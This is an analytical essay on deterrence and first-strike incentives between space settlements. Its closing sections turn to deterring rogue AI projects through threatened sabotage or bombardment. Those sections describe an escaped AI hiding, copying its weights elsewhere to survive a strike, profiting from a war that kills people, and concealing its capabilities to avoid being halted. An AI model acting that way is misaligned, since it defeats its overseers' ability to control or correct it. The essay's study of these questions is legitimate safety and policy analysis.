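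Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology, dismissed such plans two months later. According to The Press' *Scientist Says Moon Strategy Is Nonsense* (1958), he objected that a warhead from the Moon would take five days to arrive, by which time the war might be over, and that an enemy could bomb the base. His argument about delay misses Boushey's point, since certainty matters more than speed in retaliation. His stronger objection was that it would be wasteful to carry a warhead 240,000 miles to the Moon only to fire it back at a target 5,000 miles from home. The Space Review finds no mention of lunar missile bases in the work of the leading deterrence theorists.

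The air force's Deep Space Force, which Captain Donald Mixson outlined in 1959, applied the same reasoning to ships. It would have used Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. *Tough Tommy's Space Force* (Ziarnick, 2019) describes how General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, championed the idea. About 20 ships, each with a crew of 20 to 30, would have kept to separate orbits in deep space. An attack on them would have taken a day or more to arrive, and they could have dodged it, released decoys or shot back.

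The ships' own strike would take about 10 hours. The planners took this as proof that the ships were "useful as a retaliatory force only", and as insurance against an accidental attack that nobody could recall. Nobody built the ships, and the reasoning would not apply to settlements. Ten hours is slow compared with a missile that takes half an hour, but if every available weapon is slow, choosing a slow one is not evidence of its owner's intentions.

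Dispersal would transfer better. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 separate launchers, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one survives. This calculation assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently, so it would not hold if all 20 launchers depended on one command post.

Missile submarines survive mainly by hiding underwater, and space has no equivalent cover. A crewed ship has to give off heat, and its engine is bright when it changes course. A dormant weapon would be easier to hide. Near Ceres, a ten-metre rock absorbs about 12 kilowatts of sunlight and radiates it as heat. A weapon buried inside the rock and using 100 watts would add less than 1 percent to that heat. Getting it there unseen would be difficult, but a settlement could send identical spacecraft to a hundred asteroids and arm only ten.

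Allies could host some of the launchers or promise to retaliate themselves. Rice recommends basing deterrence in space on cooperation with allies, partners and even adversaries, supported by the threat of punishment. To retaliate, an ally would have to accept the victim's evidence about who attacked and risk its own habitats for people who might already be dead.

The comparison with submarines also fails after launch. Submarine missiles arrive within about half an hour, and the other side has little chance of stopping a large salvo. Retaliation from Ceres might take 19 months to reach Mars. The long travel time that allowed Ceres to launch would also give Mars time to prepare interceptors, move people underground and scatter its industry. Wohlstetter listed penetrating the enemy's defenses as a requirement for deterrence, so a force that survives an attack but can't get through those defenses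 is a poor deterrent.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Once an attack has killed the people whom the threat of retaliation was meant to protect, retaliating cannot save them. Korhonen thinks survivors would retaliate anyway, because the attack would have proved that they had an enemy willing to exterminate them. That is plausible if they expect another attack, but less plausible if the attacker's government has fallen by the time they are ready to retaliate, or if the attacker offers them a rescue ship that they need to survive.

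A threat to retaliate is even less credible if retaliation would kill bystanders. Most people in an attacking settlement would have had no say in the decision to attack, and some might be visitors from neutral settlements. A threat to destroy the attacker's mass driver and docks would be easier to carry out than a threat to open its domes. However, Korhonen expects revenge to be indiscriminate, which would give an aggressor's neighbours a reason to restrain it before it attacks.

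Being able to recall a reply makes the threat less frightening but an error less deadly. If Mars and Ceres had fired at each other, their slugs would be in flight for months, and the two could still agree to steer them all aside. Each would have to decide whether its slugs hit or miss by default. Missing by default is safer, but a destroyed settlement could not send the order to hit. Slugs that hit by default would strike back even if the settlement that launched them was destroyed, but a broken transmitter could prevent a recall and lead to thousands of deaths. Branwen suggests keeping bodies in flight towards a rival on courses that just miss, and re-aiming them after an attack. The reply would then come sooner, but to the rival this would look like a permanent attack in progress.

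Automatic retaliation would remove doubts about anyone's resolve, but it would also make every fault in the trigger dangerous. If a system had a 1 percent chance per year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken firing within 50 years would be about 40 percent, or 63 percent if two settlements each had such a system. Losing contact with the home settlement would be a poor trigger because it can happen without an attack. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks roughly every two years, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio signals. A fire or a civil war could also silence a settlement.

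Long flight times reduce this danger because nobody has to hurry. Korhonen points out that forces whose weapons take decades to arrive don't have to stay on high alert. A hidden fleet near Ceres could likewise wait a month after the last signal, make its own observations and ask other settlements what happened, without much weakening its threat to retaliate.

The fleet would still need to know whom to attack. If the settlement were destroyed before it could send its tracking data, the fleet could only stay idle or strike an enemy chosen in advance. If Mars were the default target of Ceres's fleet, a third party that knew this could secretly destroy Ceres and leave the fleet to destroy Mars.

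## Would a settlement gain by striking first?

Suppose people on Mars suspect that Ceres is about to attack. If Mars strikes first, Ceres may still retaliate, so Mars expects some loss, $A$. If Mars waits and Ceres strikes, Mars expects a larger loss, $B$. If neither strikes, Mars loses nothing. Let $q$ be the probability, as Mars's leaders judge it, that Ceres will strike. Waiting then costs Mars $qB$ on average and striking costs it $A$, so Mars does better to strike if

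$$q > \frac{A}{B}$$

Let 100 stand for the loss of everything Mars has. If both sides protect their launchers well, Mars might lose 60 by striking first and 80 if Ceres strikes first. Mars should then wait unless it thinks Ceres is more than 75 percent likely to attack. If the launchers are exposed, a first strike by Mars would destroy most of those on Ceres, so Mars might lose only 10 by striking first but 100 if Ceres strikes first. Mars would then do better to strike first if it thought an attack was more than 10 percent likely.

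Ellsberg built this model at RAND for the United States and the Soviet Union in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), and called the threshold the "critical risk". The critical risk depends on the ratio of the two losses, while first-strike advantage depends on the difference between them. Losses of 5 and 25 give the same advantage as losses of 60 and 80, but a critical risk of only 20 percent.

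Ellsberg's version also allows for losses during peace. If those losses are $C$, the threshold becomes $(A-C)/(B-C)$. Suppose Mars is already losing 40 to a blockade. With $A = 60$ and $B = 80$, the threshold falls from 75 percent to 50 percent. An enemy that withholds a settlement's spare parts therefore gives that settlement more reason to strike first.

Ellsberg used the model to criticize a plan to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The Soviets could destroy them in a surprise attack, so the missiles would hardly raise the Soviet loss from striking first, but they would greatly raise the Soviet loss from an American first strike. Suppose Ceres expects to lose 60 if it strikes first and 80 if Mars does, and Mars then puts exposed launchers on a nearby asteroid. If this raises the losses to 61 and 100, Ceres's threshold for striking first falls from 75 to 61 percent,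 so the new launchers make an attack on Mars more likely.

Ellsberg thought his model was at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and it leaves out a great deal. It offers only a choice between striking now and never striking, although a party that waits can decide later. It omits negotiation, limited attacks, third parties and deaths on the other side. It also treats a settlement as a single calculating person, although Ellsberg warned that real decisions can be impulsive, poorly coordinated or unauthorized.

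For settlements, the most important omission is probably flight time. If Mars can launch its weapons before those from Ceres arrive, it loses little by waiting, so $B$ falls towards $A$ and the threshold rises towards 100 percent.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The model also takes $q$ as given. Schelling asked whether fear itself could raise it. His paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958; later a chapter of Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

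Schelling first tried and failed to reproduce this spiral with two perfectly rational players. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attacks 0. He also gave each player a known chance of attacking through error or madness, even after deciding to wait. If that chance is 20 percent for each, deciding to wait is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both decide to wait. If it is 80 percent for each, deciding to wait is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The danger either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty, and the players' fear of each other's fear adds nothing to it.

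The spiral does appear if the players are nervous, or if they rely on alarms that can be wrong. A radar operator can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. With the same equipment, a rule that catches more planes also raises more false alarms. A side that grows more afraid of attack will therefore fire on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to fire by mistake. The other side sees this and becomes willing to fire on weaker evidence too.

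Suppose Mars and Ceres each start a crisis with a 6 percent chance of attacking by mistake. Each then repeatedly makes its alarms more sensitive, and each adjustment sets its chance at 6 percent plus half of the other's current chance. Both chances rise to 9 percent, then to 10.5, and level off at 12. If each settlement's threshold for striking first is a 75 percent chance that the other will attack, the risk of accidental war about doubles. If both thresholds are 10 percent, the second adjustment crosses them, and each settlement then has a sound reason to attack on purpose. These numbers are invented, but the result agrees with Ellsberg's suggestion that reciprocal fear matters most when both thresholds are low.

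Political scientists still disagree about how much of this holds up under analysis. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions that ensure a game is completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, cites Powell as having shown that rational adversaries do not fall into Schelling's spiral. Schelling had reached much the same result for players who make no mistakes, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A settlement's safety, however, would depend on telescopes and software that produce errors and on frightened officials who make mistakes.

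Mars and Ceres would both benefit if they agreed to make their alarms less sensitive, but neither can observe the rule the other will follow in an emergency. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the poorer side's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Mars might likewise pay for better telescopes on Ceres. The two settlements could also build forces that can safely wait, which would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm, as Schelling put it in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

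Fearon doubts that the advantage of going first often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before then. He thinks it more often makes a dispute harder to settle. Suppose Mars would win a war with probability $p_f$ if it attacked first and $p_s$ if Ceres did. If the settlements' costs of war, measured against the value of what they dispute, are $c_M$ and $c_C$, a peaceful division that neither wants to break exists only if

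$$p_f - p_s < c_M + c_C$$

If Mars would win 80 percent of the time by striking first and 30 percent by striking second, peace requires that the two sides' combined losses from war exceed half the value of what they are disputing. A fragile settlement is likely to have both thin domes and exposed launchers. Thin domes make peace easier to keep because war would do severe damage to both sides, while exposed launchers make it harder because they increase the advantage of striking first.

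Fearon compares rivals who would each gain by striking first to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often discourage betrayal by retaliating. That fails when the first betrayal kills the victim, as a surprise attack might destroy a small settlement.

### Would Earth and Mars end in a first strike?

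Forrest Landry argues that fear of a surprise attack would make war between Earth and Mars certain. Remmelt (2023) presented his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*. Landry expects communication between the planets to be too slow and limited for them to remain one culture. Small differences would grow, and their technologies would diverge along with their cultures, until neither planet could know which weapons of mass destruction the other had developed. Each would know only that the other could destroy it at any moment, without warning and with no possible defense. Landry concludes that one of them would "for sure" strike first and annihilate the other.

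In forum comments under the name flandry19, Landry said the claim covered a period of up to about 1,000 years. He added that Earth and Mars would lack the common stake in survival that nuclear powers on Earth have because a war would ruin their shared climate. He also acknowledged that he had put the post together quickly and needed to rewrite it.

His premise about communication is weak. A message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so public news would reach Mars about as soon as most people on Earth heard it. Secret weapons would be harder to track, but rival states on Earth have the same difficulty, and inspectors could travel to Mars. Larks, who replied on the forum, pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, and that Australians showed no desire to attack Britain. That example is selective, since Britain's American colonies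 were closer and fought it for their independence.

Landry answered that technology makes cultures change faster than they did under the British or Roman Empire, and that modern societies have become more polarized even though everybody can watch the evening news. If that is true, people can grow apart even when their messages arrive without delay. This makes divergence more plausible but gives no reason to fear Mars in particular.

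Landry's claim that an attack would come without warning also fails for any weapon that engineers know how to build. Rocks and slugs take weeks or months to arrive, and a good telescope might find them days or weeks before impact. Detection is a poor answer over the full 1,000 years Landry considers, however, because somebody might build projectiles that approach the speed of light and leave the target only seconds or minutes to react.

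Even if the planets did lose track of each other's weapons, they would not necessarily strike first. Each would fear the other more, but attacking would also be more dangerous, because a government that doesn't know what its rival has built can't be sure of destroying it all. Suppose Earth would lose 10 by striking first if Mars has no hidden launchers and 90 if it has some. If the two cases are equally likely, Earth's expected loss from striking is 50. If Earth would lose 100 by being struck first and nothing if no attack came, it should expect to lose less by striking only when the chance of a Martian attack is above 50 percent. If Earth knew that Mars had no hidden launchers, that threshold would be 10 percent.

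Landry's argument about time is stronger. If the chance of a first strike were 0.1 percent every year, the chance of at least one over 1,000 years would be 63 percent. But at 0.01 percent a year it would be less than 10 percent, and the yearly chance could fall as people built better defenses, spread out or made agreements. JWS, another commenter, objected that nobody can predict how human knowledge and societies will develop over such a period. The argument therefore falls well short of showing that a strike would "inevitably" happen. Daniel_Eth suggested that one planet might have good enough technology to simply keep watch on the other.

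### Preventive war and unequal growth

A party that sees no present threat can still attack because it expects to grow weaker, which is called preventive war. *Colder Wars* cites the Americans who wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb, or at least before it had many. Fearon considers this motive more common than the fear of an imminent attack, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

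Fearon asks why the two sides don't make a deal. War destroys things they could have divided, so some division always exists that both would prefer to fighting. His answer is a commitment problem. The rising side can promise to be moderate later, but once it is stronger it will have a strong incentive to break the promise, and nobody can force it to comply.

Suppose Mars and Ceres dispute an asteroid whose ice is worth 1 a year. Both value each year's ice at 90 percent of the previous year's, so the whole future supply is worth 10 today. A war would give all the ice to the winner and cost each side 2. Ceres has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but Mars is growing, and from next year Ceres's chance will be 30 percent.

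- If Ceres fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 10, minus 2, which is 5.
- If Ceres waits, Mars can let it have all of this year's ice, worth 1. From next year, however, Mars can demand 90 percent, because Ceres's remaining share would be worth as much to it as a war it would probably lose. Waiting is worth 1.9 in total.
- If Mars could bind itself to leave Ceres 60 percent forever, Ceres would get 6 and Mars 4. Both would prefer this to war, which is worth 5 to Ceres and 1 to Mars.

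Ceres attacks because it would have to accept worse peace terms as it declined, and Mars can't bind itself not to demand them. Neither side has misunderstood the other, and Ceres doesn't fear a later attack by Mars. In this example, Ceres would accept its decline only if the damage it suffered from war exceeded 6. Thin domes would probably make the damage far greater than that if the quarrel were only about ice. If Ceres expected to lose its independence or its oxygen supply, the stakes could be as large as the damage.

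Settlements could easily grow at different rates. One with 10,000 people that grows by 5 percent a year overtakes one with 20,000 people and 1 percent growth in about 18 years, and after 40 years it is more than twice as large. Such gradual growth gives both sides time to adjust. The danger comes from sudden changes, such as the completion of a large mass driver. Neighbouring settlements might see the last months of construction as their last good chance to stop it. Launch windows could make the deadline tighter, since low-energy opportunities to travel between Mars and Ceres are 38 months apart.

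The rising party can sometimes remove the danger by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. Mars could let Ceres own half of the new mass driver, or have a joint crew control it. But a concession can also make things worse. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive war, first-strike advantage and disputes over things that affect future power, such as Czechoslovakia during the 1938 Munich crisis. If Ceres bought peace by handing over an asteroid that Mars could use as a launch site, Mars could demand more next time.

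Fearon's and Powell's models predict that a rising party will keep the peace, because it gains by waiting. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway. Ceres therefore could not be sure that Mars would keep the peace just because Mars was growing stronger.

### Deudney and Globus on wars between worlds

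Deudney expects settlement to produce many such rivalries. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, he notes that military competition drove much of human activity in space, and asks why anyone believes conflicts will not spread there. People dismiss hopes of ending rivalry on Earth as utopian, he says, even though states there depend on each other and large wars are practically suicidal. He finds it odd that the same people see no problem with those states learning to move asteroids.

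According to Globus's summary of *Dark Skies*, Deudney also argues that frontiers tend to be violent and that their wars draw in the powers that back the settlers. Space is an endless frontier, he argues, and groups that had lived far apart for generations might feel so little for each other when they met that the stronger would exterminate the weaker. Perkovich (2022), in *An Inflection Point for Space*, a largely admiring review of the book, quotes Deudney's comparison of a Mars colony to "the first cancer cell that appears in a human body", which is dangerous because of what it will grow into.

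Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Deudney seems to assume that colonies would come into conflict with Earth and doesn't adequately explain why. He also thinks Deudney overlooks how far nuclear deterrence may have restrained the great powers. This is a serious gap in a forecast of war between worlds, because divergence can explain why two settlements might dislike each other, but whether they fight depends on what each would lose.

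In The Space Review, Globus argues that plentiful resources would make wars over them obsolete. He adds that any war that did happen would be very unlikely to reach more than a small fraction of settlers, because they would be spread so widely. His most important point is that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. If everyone stays on Earth, a nuclear war could end humanity, and Globus cites the First World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis as signs that such a war could start by accident. With advanced settlements elsewhere, survivors could repopulate the planet.

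The point about plenty is the least convincing. Settlers could have all the metal they want and still quarrel over a good launch site, a scarce catalyst or who governs whom. Fearon's commitment problem can also arise between rich parties, because it depends on changes in their relative strength.

The missing comparison is a fair criticism, but Globus and Deudney are partly measuring different risks. More settlements can mean both more wars and a smaller chance of extinction. Suppose each pair of settlements has a 1 percent chance of war in a century. Ten settlements form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one war is 36 percent, although no single war is likely to kill everyone. According to Globus, Deudney rates war between worlds as catastrophic rather than existential. The survivors in Globus's argument would also have to live without imports from Earth, which early settlements could not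 do. Humanity's survival elsewhere would do little to reassure the leaders of a settlement deciding whether to fire first.

### Third parties and recallable weapons

A third settlement can restrain the other two. Suppose Mars would lose 10 by striking Ceres first and 100 if Ceres struck first. Mars would then gain by striking only if it thought the chance of an attack by Ceres was above 10 percent. If striking used up most of Mars's weapons, Vesta might exploit that weakness and inflict a further loss of 30, which would raise the threshold to 40 percent. An alliance that promised to avenge Ceres would raise it further.

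More neighbours also mean more possible attackers. If five neighbours each have a 3 percent chance of attacking Mars, the chance that at least one will is 14 percent. That is above the 10 percent threshold, but it doesn't justify a first strike, because attacking one neighbour removes only its 3 percent. The combined risk does give Mars a reason to keep its alarms sensitive. Schelling noted that two parties have less reason to relax their alarms if somebody else might attack them. He compared them to two armed watchmen in the same dark building, who may shoot each other because each has to be ready for a burglar.

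A third party may also want the other two to fight. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns with work on "catalytic war", in which somebody provokes a war between two others through an act that either of them might have committed. Burns considered warning systems that would let each side see the other's radar screens. If Mars and Ceres shared their telescope data live, each could tell whether the same object had alarmed the other, and a provocateur would have to fool both.

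Recallable weapons make a launch less dangerous but also more tempting, because a settlement in doubt can fire and keep negotiating. Recall helps only if it is reliable enough to make up for the extra launches. Suppose a settlement would fire weapons it can't recall in 1 percent of false alarms, but might fire recallable ones in 10 percent. If the recall fails one time in 20, 0.5 percent of false alarms end in an impact, half as many as without recall. If it fails one time in five, 2 percent do, which is twice as many as without recall.

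A settlement could also launch slugs to put pressure on an opponent, promising to call them back in return for a concession. Schelling explained that nobody believes a man who threatens to drown himself and his companion in a boat unless the companion rows, but a man who starts rocking the boat is more persuasive. He described a threat that imposes a 1 percent risk of disaster on both sides for every week the opponent refuses to comply. If a settlement had a 1 percent chance each week of losing control of its slugs, the risk would add up to 56 percent over the 19-month flight between Mars and Ceres. Schelling's tactic requires an opponent who can comply quickly, which is difficult when every proposal and answer takes minutes or hours to arrive and the dispute may take months to settle.

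A weapon's slowness alone can reassure an opponent. Cole and Cox, the inventors of the "planetoid bomb", argued that no enemy would fear a captured asteroid as a surprise weapon, because it would take several hours to bring down. According to Deudney, they also claimed that its owner might escape retaliation by passing the impact off as a natural catastrophe. The second claim weakens the reassurance, because an attacker who expects to escape blame has much less to lose by striking first, and its neighbours have good reason to worry.

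### Unequal vulnerability

The examples so far have mostly assumed that Mars and Ceres stand to lose the same amount. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, gives a simple measure for pairs that may be unequal. The instability of a pair is the product of the two sides' first-strike advantages, where each side's advantage is $B-A$. The table applies this measure to three invented cases.

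| | Mars: loss if it strikes first, or if Ceres does | Mars's threshold | Ceres: loss if it strikes first, or if Mars does | Ceres's threshold | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both protect their launchers** | 60 or 80 | 75% | 60 or 80 | 75% | 400 |
| **Both leave them exposed** | 10 or 100 | 10% | 10 or 100 | 10% | 8,100 |
| **Mars is buried deep, Ceres has thin domes** | 2 or 20 | 10% | 80 or 90 | 89% | 180 |

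By this measure the unequal pair is the most stable. The course page also classifies the early American nuclear monopoly as stable, because the Soviet Union could not damage the United States whoever struck first. But Mars's threshold in the unequal pair is only 10 percent, the same as in the worst case. Mars has little to lose whoever strikes first, so a modest suspicion or prize could be enough to make it attack.

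Ceres could still have reason to strike first, even though its threshold is an 89 percent chance of being attacked. If people on Ceres learn that Mars suspects them and has crossed its own threshold, they should expect an attack with near certainty, so they should strike first too. The same thing happens in Schelling's game if one player has an 80 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the other a 20 percent chance. The player with the 20 percent chance attacks in self-defence, and the other foresees this and attacks too.

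Schelling found that both players in such a game can gain if the one who would attack in self-defence can no longer surprise the other. Mars could keep its launchers a month from readiness and in view of inspectors from Ceres, which would give Ceres time to prepare its full retaliation. If that raised Mars's loss from striking first from 2 to 15, Mars's threshold would rise from 10 to 75 percent, and Ceres would have much less reason to fire first.

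## Could the threat of bombardment deter a rogue AI project?

Mars and Ceres have so far threatened each other with retaliation for an attack. To stop a rogue AI project, they would have to threaten it over what it is building. People have already argued for such threats on Earth. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, wrote in TIME in 2023 that the countries taking part should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

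### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM, the regime of threatened sabotage, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They expect that the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower everyone else. Other states would risk war to prevent that, and the leading state, knowing this, would restrain its project rather than fight.

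The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks and then kinetic attacks on data centers, and ends with threats against assets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the target another chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues thought kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary. That may be true on Earth, where spies can bribe an engineer and hackers can reach a power plant. But a settlement on an asteroid could switch off its antenna and turn away visitors, which would leave its rivals few options other than kinetic attack.

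To maintain MAIM, states also have to weigh costs and benefits rationally and know that their rivals are ready to strike. They have to leave their data centers unhardened, build them far from cities so that an attack kills few civilians, and accept inspections.

### Why critics doubt that it would work

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible and easy to trace, and retaliation is very likely to succeed. AI development advances in small steps, so a rival never sees one event that clearly calls for a response. The work may take place in hidden or scattered data centers, and a state can rebuild a data center after an attack or move the work elsewhere.

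They also worry about escalation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would therefore risk nuclear war even on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks, and its leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence. MAIM also depends on governments changing their views, since most now consider training an AI model normal and firing missiles at a data center outrageous.

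David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judged the proposal against a checklist from deterrence theory. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing a red line that the deterring side can monitor and communicate. That side must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened losses must exceed what the target stands to gain, and the target must be responsive to losses at all.

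Abecassis thinks the red lines are MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that a rival would have almost no time left by then. Inspections would give more warning, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them, and a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see without inspections.

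He also expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. Developers can restore the last good copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese players usually sabotaged each other and kept going.

We can put numbers on this objection. Suppose success is worth $V$ to a project's leaders, the attempt costs them $c$, and sabotage stops them with probability $s$. If sabotage brings a further punishment $P$, and a project that succeeds is too powerful to punish, the attempt isn't worth making when

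$$s > \frac{V-c}{V+P}$$

With $V = 100$, $c = 5$ and no further punishment, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time to deter the project. If the leaders would also lose 100 in punishment, 48 percent is enough. A state that can't rely on its sabotage therefore has a reason to threaten the rival's cities as well, so Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial to punishment. He acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up even if sabotage were less likely to work.

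### The reply, and the debate since

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation. MAIM instead threatens preemption, as the United States did with Iran's nuclear program. They argue that MAIM therefore doesn't require a force that survives a first strike, and that the fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody would ever learn who sabotaged it.

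They also defend vague red lines. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. They say most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to interfere. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it isn't decisive, because a project that has to harden itself against attack has less to spend on research.

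The reply answers the comparison with nuclear retaliation, but the argument then depends entirely on whether the sabotage works, and Abecassis's objection is strongest on that point. The reply also relies on present conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja note that modern data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

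The dispute is still open. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites both sides, along with a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack. Kinetic strikes now also appear in more ordinary policy writing. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former American official Jacob Stokes lists sabotage, cyberattack and finally bombing, which he calls the most dangerous, as options if China is about to reach human-level AI first.

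### Five conditions for a threat from space

Threatening bombardment can deter a project on another world only if five conditions hold. The settlement making the threat must detect the project, its weapons must arrive in time, and the strike must be able to stop the work. The project's leaders must also believe the strike will come and value what it would destroy. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time.

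**Detection** is easier than on Earth in one respect, because a computer turns nearly all its power into heat, and in space that heat can leave only as radiation. By the figures in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a radiator at 20°C near Earth gets rid of 633 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data center would need 1.6 square kilometres of radiators. Such a data center would give off about 80,000 times as much heat as a ten-metre rock near Ceres.

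But observers can tell from heat only how much power a site uses, and an aluminium smelter could look much the same. A project could also hide its heat by burying its computers in ice. One gigawatt melts about three tonnes of ice a second, or some 94 million tonnes a year, which is a cube less than half a kilometre on each side. Ceres has far more ice than that. Observers might see nothing from outside, and would need inspectors to find out what the power was for.

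**Arrival in time** is a much bigger problem than for MAIM on Earth. If a project on Mars started just after a launch window closed, a projectile sent from Earth by the low-energy route would arrive almost three years later. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, so it might finish before the projectile arrived. If it takes days or weeks, as Abecassis fears, only weapons already near Mars could interfere. The settlement making the threat would have to station weapons there beforehand, use much faster ones, or set its red line years before the dangerous stage.

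A recallable slug would at least give the project's leaders months to back down before a fixed deadline. But they could use those months to finish the work and prepare a defense, and everyone else on Mars would have to trust Earth's word about the target.

**Stopping the project** depends on what the attacker destroys. A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, a settlement could transmit it to another planet in less than two days, long before a slug on the low-energy route could arrive. Bombing the site after that would destroy the computers, but the transmitted copy would survive.

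Model weights can't be used without chips, though, and an early settlement would probably have to import its chips from Earth. A strike on the only large computer on Mars could therefore set the project back by years, particularly if it hit before training had finished. Abecassis would rather draw red lines earlier, around chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. On Mars, inspectors could search the freighters bringing in advanced chips as an alternative to bombing.

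A threat to destroy an unfinished project is more believable than a threat of revenge, because Earth would have a selfish reason to destroy a project that it thought might kill everyone. But Earth would have to be very sure before it struck, because it might be wrong about the danger, and the strike could start a war with the settlement or alarm a neighbour that misread the launch.

**What the leaders value** varies most from case to case.

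| | A state's data center in Earth orbit | A Martian settlement's project | An escaped AI with its own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can others detect it?** | Yes, but they can't see what it is computing | Its power use may be visible, but buried computers need inspection | They have to search for it, and it has reason to hide |
| **Can a strike arrive in time?** | Yes, usually within hours | Perhaps not from Earth, unless weapons are already near Mars | Only if somebody finds it early |
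| **Would a strike stop it?** | Probably for one large station, but the state can carry on elsewhere | For years, if the chips are imported and nobody else has the weights | Not if a working copy survives |
| **Is the threat believable?** | Doubtful, because the state can retaliate | More so if the computers are far from the habitats | Yes, because others would have little reason to spare it |
| **Do its leaders value what is at risk?** | Yes, they have people and an economy to lose | Yes, while people are in charge | Unknown, but it doesn't need habitats |

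The threat of bombardment seems most likely to deter a Martian settlement that is still run by people, imports its chips and keeps them in one place, if the weapons are already nearby. An escaped AI would give others the strongest reasons to make the threat, but it seems the hardest to deter.

### Computers do not need air

If the hull leaks, a computer doesn't need rescue within minutes as a habitat's residents would, because it can run without air. It still needs power, cooling and spare parts.

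Chips need much less radiation shielding than people do. The Stanford torus, a proposed habitat for people, would carry 4.5 tonnes of shielding per square metre. Forethought takes ten millimetres of aluminium, or 27 kilograms per square metre, as typical protection for chips in low orbit. In ground tests, one of Google's AI chips first showed memory irregularities at 2,000 rad but had no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad, about 30 times the dose that would kill half of an untreated human population.

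Computers also fail more gradually than habitats. If pellets destroy a third of a data center's machines, the rest can usually keep working, though more slowly, so an attacker has to keep destroying them. Losing a third of a habitat's hull may kill everyone inside, and one accurate hit may be enough to do it. The difference has limits, because thin shielding makes an orbital computer easy to damage, and its solar panels and radiators are as exposed as a habitat's.

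Threatening habitats may stop a project led by people but have no effect on one led by an AI. The AI might even gain from a war that killed the people and left its hardware running.

For a while, an escaped AI might still need people to supply it. Forethought assumes that about 9 percent of the chips in orbit would fail each year, with no one to replace them. At that rate, an AI that couldn't make or buy chips would have 62 percent of its computing power left after five years and 15 percent after 20. A chip embargo would therefore slowly weaken an escaped AI unless it had its own chip factory.

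*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Once an AI no longer depends on people, their only remaining leverage is their ability to harm it. The paper therefore recommends monitoring dependence as well as capability. It also warns against halting an AI based on its capability alone, because that would give every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do. These results depend on assumptions, including that an AI becomes more independent and loses less from conflict as its capability grows.

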